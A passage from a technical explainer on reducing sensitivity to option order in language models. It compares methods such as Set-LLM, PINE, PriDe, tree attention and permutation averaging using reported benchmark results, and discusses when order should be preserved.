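| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 79.1 | 85.8 | 84.9 |

With a single run, Set-LLM beat the majority vote in 16 of 20 cases. The main drawback is the fine-tuning, which took one to four hours on one GPU for each model and test. The options also had to appear without letters or numbers, because these labels would have put them in an order again.

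PINE's results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge pairs of answers to reasoning problems, and report that PINE raised its accuracy from 78.9%, with the pairs in random order, to 87.6%. But without PINE, the model scored 87.8% when the better answer was always first and 80.3% when it was always second, so its accuracy in random order should be about 84%. The real gain may be nearer 3.5 points than 8.7. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation reduces a reported gain of 8.1 points to almost nothing.

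On questions about documents, PINE raised Llama 3 70B's average accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents and lowered it by 2.0 points with 20. It helps on these questions by protecting against a bad document order rather than by improving average accuracy. PINE took about twice as long as the ordinary model to judge a pair of answers and about eight times as long with 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues had not optimised the code.

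### Tests on current decision models

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) directly compared several of these approaches in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. A decision model reads a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each in one pass, without writing any text, so thinking can't help it. Developers use such models to route documents or choose an agent's next tool.

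Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, and all were sensitive to order. On MMLU-Pro, worst-case accuracy was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than average accuracy. For OpenAI's Decisions API, the gap was 2.2% when it sorted customer requests into 4 categories and 55.8% with 151. Part of that increase comes from the measure, because the number of orders tested equaled the number of options. With 151 categories, an answer had to be right in 151 orders instead of 4 to count as correct in the worst case.

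They then trained a baseline model from Qwen3-1.7B and applied each remedy to it or to a version trained the same way. The table gives averages over seven tests. The drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Drop | Tokens processed, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9 | 10.4 | 1 |
| PriDe | 67.9 | 12.5 | about 1 |
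| Average of 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 | 2 |
| Average of 4 random orders | 68.5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Average of 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Shortlist, then rotations | 68.5 | 0.0 | 14–32 |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Tree attention, trained | 67.9 | 0.0 | 1 |

The drops for random orders are close to the 7.4, 5.2 and 3.7 points that the square-root rule predicts. The shortlist method scores each option separately and then averages over rotations of the best few. It removes the drop, but a question with 151 options typically takes 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for the baseline.

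PriDe made the drop larger, mostly on three small tests with many options. One of them had 200 questions and 151 options, so PriDe had to estimate 151 preferences from 5% of the questions, or ten, which is far too few. But PriDe didn't help on the larger tests either. Liu and colleagues had spread the right answers evenly over the positions in training, which probably left little general preference for PriDe to remove. They also applied PriDe to positions instead of letters. The result is therefore weak evidence against using PriDe on a model with a strong label bias.

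Tree attention is similar to Set-LLM in that the options share a starting position and can't attend to one another. Training with it did not reduce average accuracy, but took about 20% longer per step. The trained model was nearly as fast as the baseline on short questions, but took 598 milliseconds instead of 413 on long documents. This is the best result in the comparison. *Bias by Necessity* claims that removing order effects is infeasible because it requires a factorial number of runs, but tree attention avoids those runs.

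The model still needs to encode each option with access to the question. When Liu and colleagues removed that access, average accuracy fell to 60.5%. Accuracy on questions such as "which is NOT …" was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline. Training on reshuffled options, a common alternative to changing the model's design, only reduced the drop to 9.8 points after two passes through the data.

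These experiments used one family of small models. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter version, which was equally invariant, but nobody has shown that the largest general-purpose models would keep their abilities after such a change. Users of closed models can't alter the attention mask, so averaging is usually the only one of these methods they can use.

### When order should stay

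Removing order destroys information when the order matters, as in stories, instructions and code. If x = 2, adding 3 and then doubling gives 10, while doubling and then adding 3 gives 7. A model that treated the two instructions as a set would have to return the same answer for both orders.

These methods also have to preserve word order within each item. Egressy and Stühmer tested a version of Gemma 2B that ignored the order of all the words in the prompt. It was perfectly order-invariant but scored 49.1% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 79.9% for Set-LLM with the same training.

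*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly reorders only complete units, and only when the expected answer stays the same. Applying this rule takes judgement, because an ordinary prompt doesn't mark which parts are interchangeable. A developer who wants to treat ranked search results as a set can keep the ranking by writing each document's rank into its text.

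### Why consistent answers can be wrong

Order invariance makes a model's answers consistent but adds no knowledge, so a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can choose Sydney in every order. Among the decision models that Liu and colleagues tested, Jeva 4B never changed its answer when the order changed, and it was right 64.1% of the time. The slightly larger d3-mini changed its answer in 5.9% of comparisons between orders, but it answered 72.7% of questions correctly in every tested order.

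Averaging can also make an unstable answer consistently wrong. Suppose a model is right in 10 of the 24 orders of a question and chooses the same wrong option in the other 14. A single random order gives the right answer 42% of the time, but a majority vote over all 24 never does. If the model is instead right in 14 orders and wrong in 10, the vote is always right. Some flips don't affect accuracy because they are between two wrong answers, as 34% were in the unrounded Qwen3-0.6B.

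Disagreement between orders can also warn that an answer may be wrong. Khan and colleagues measured how many of the four rotations agreed with the averaged answer. In the unrounded Qwen3-1.7B, a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. A model with built-in invariance gives the same answer in every order, so its users lose this signal and need another way to find answers worth checking.
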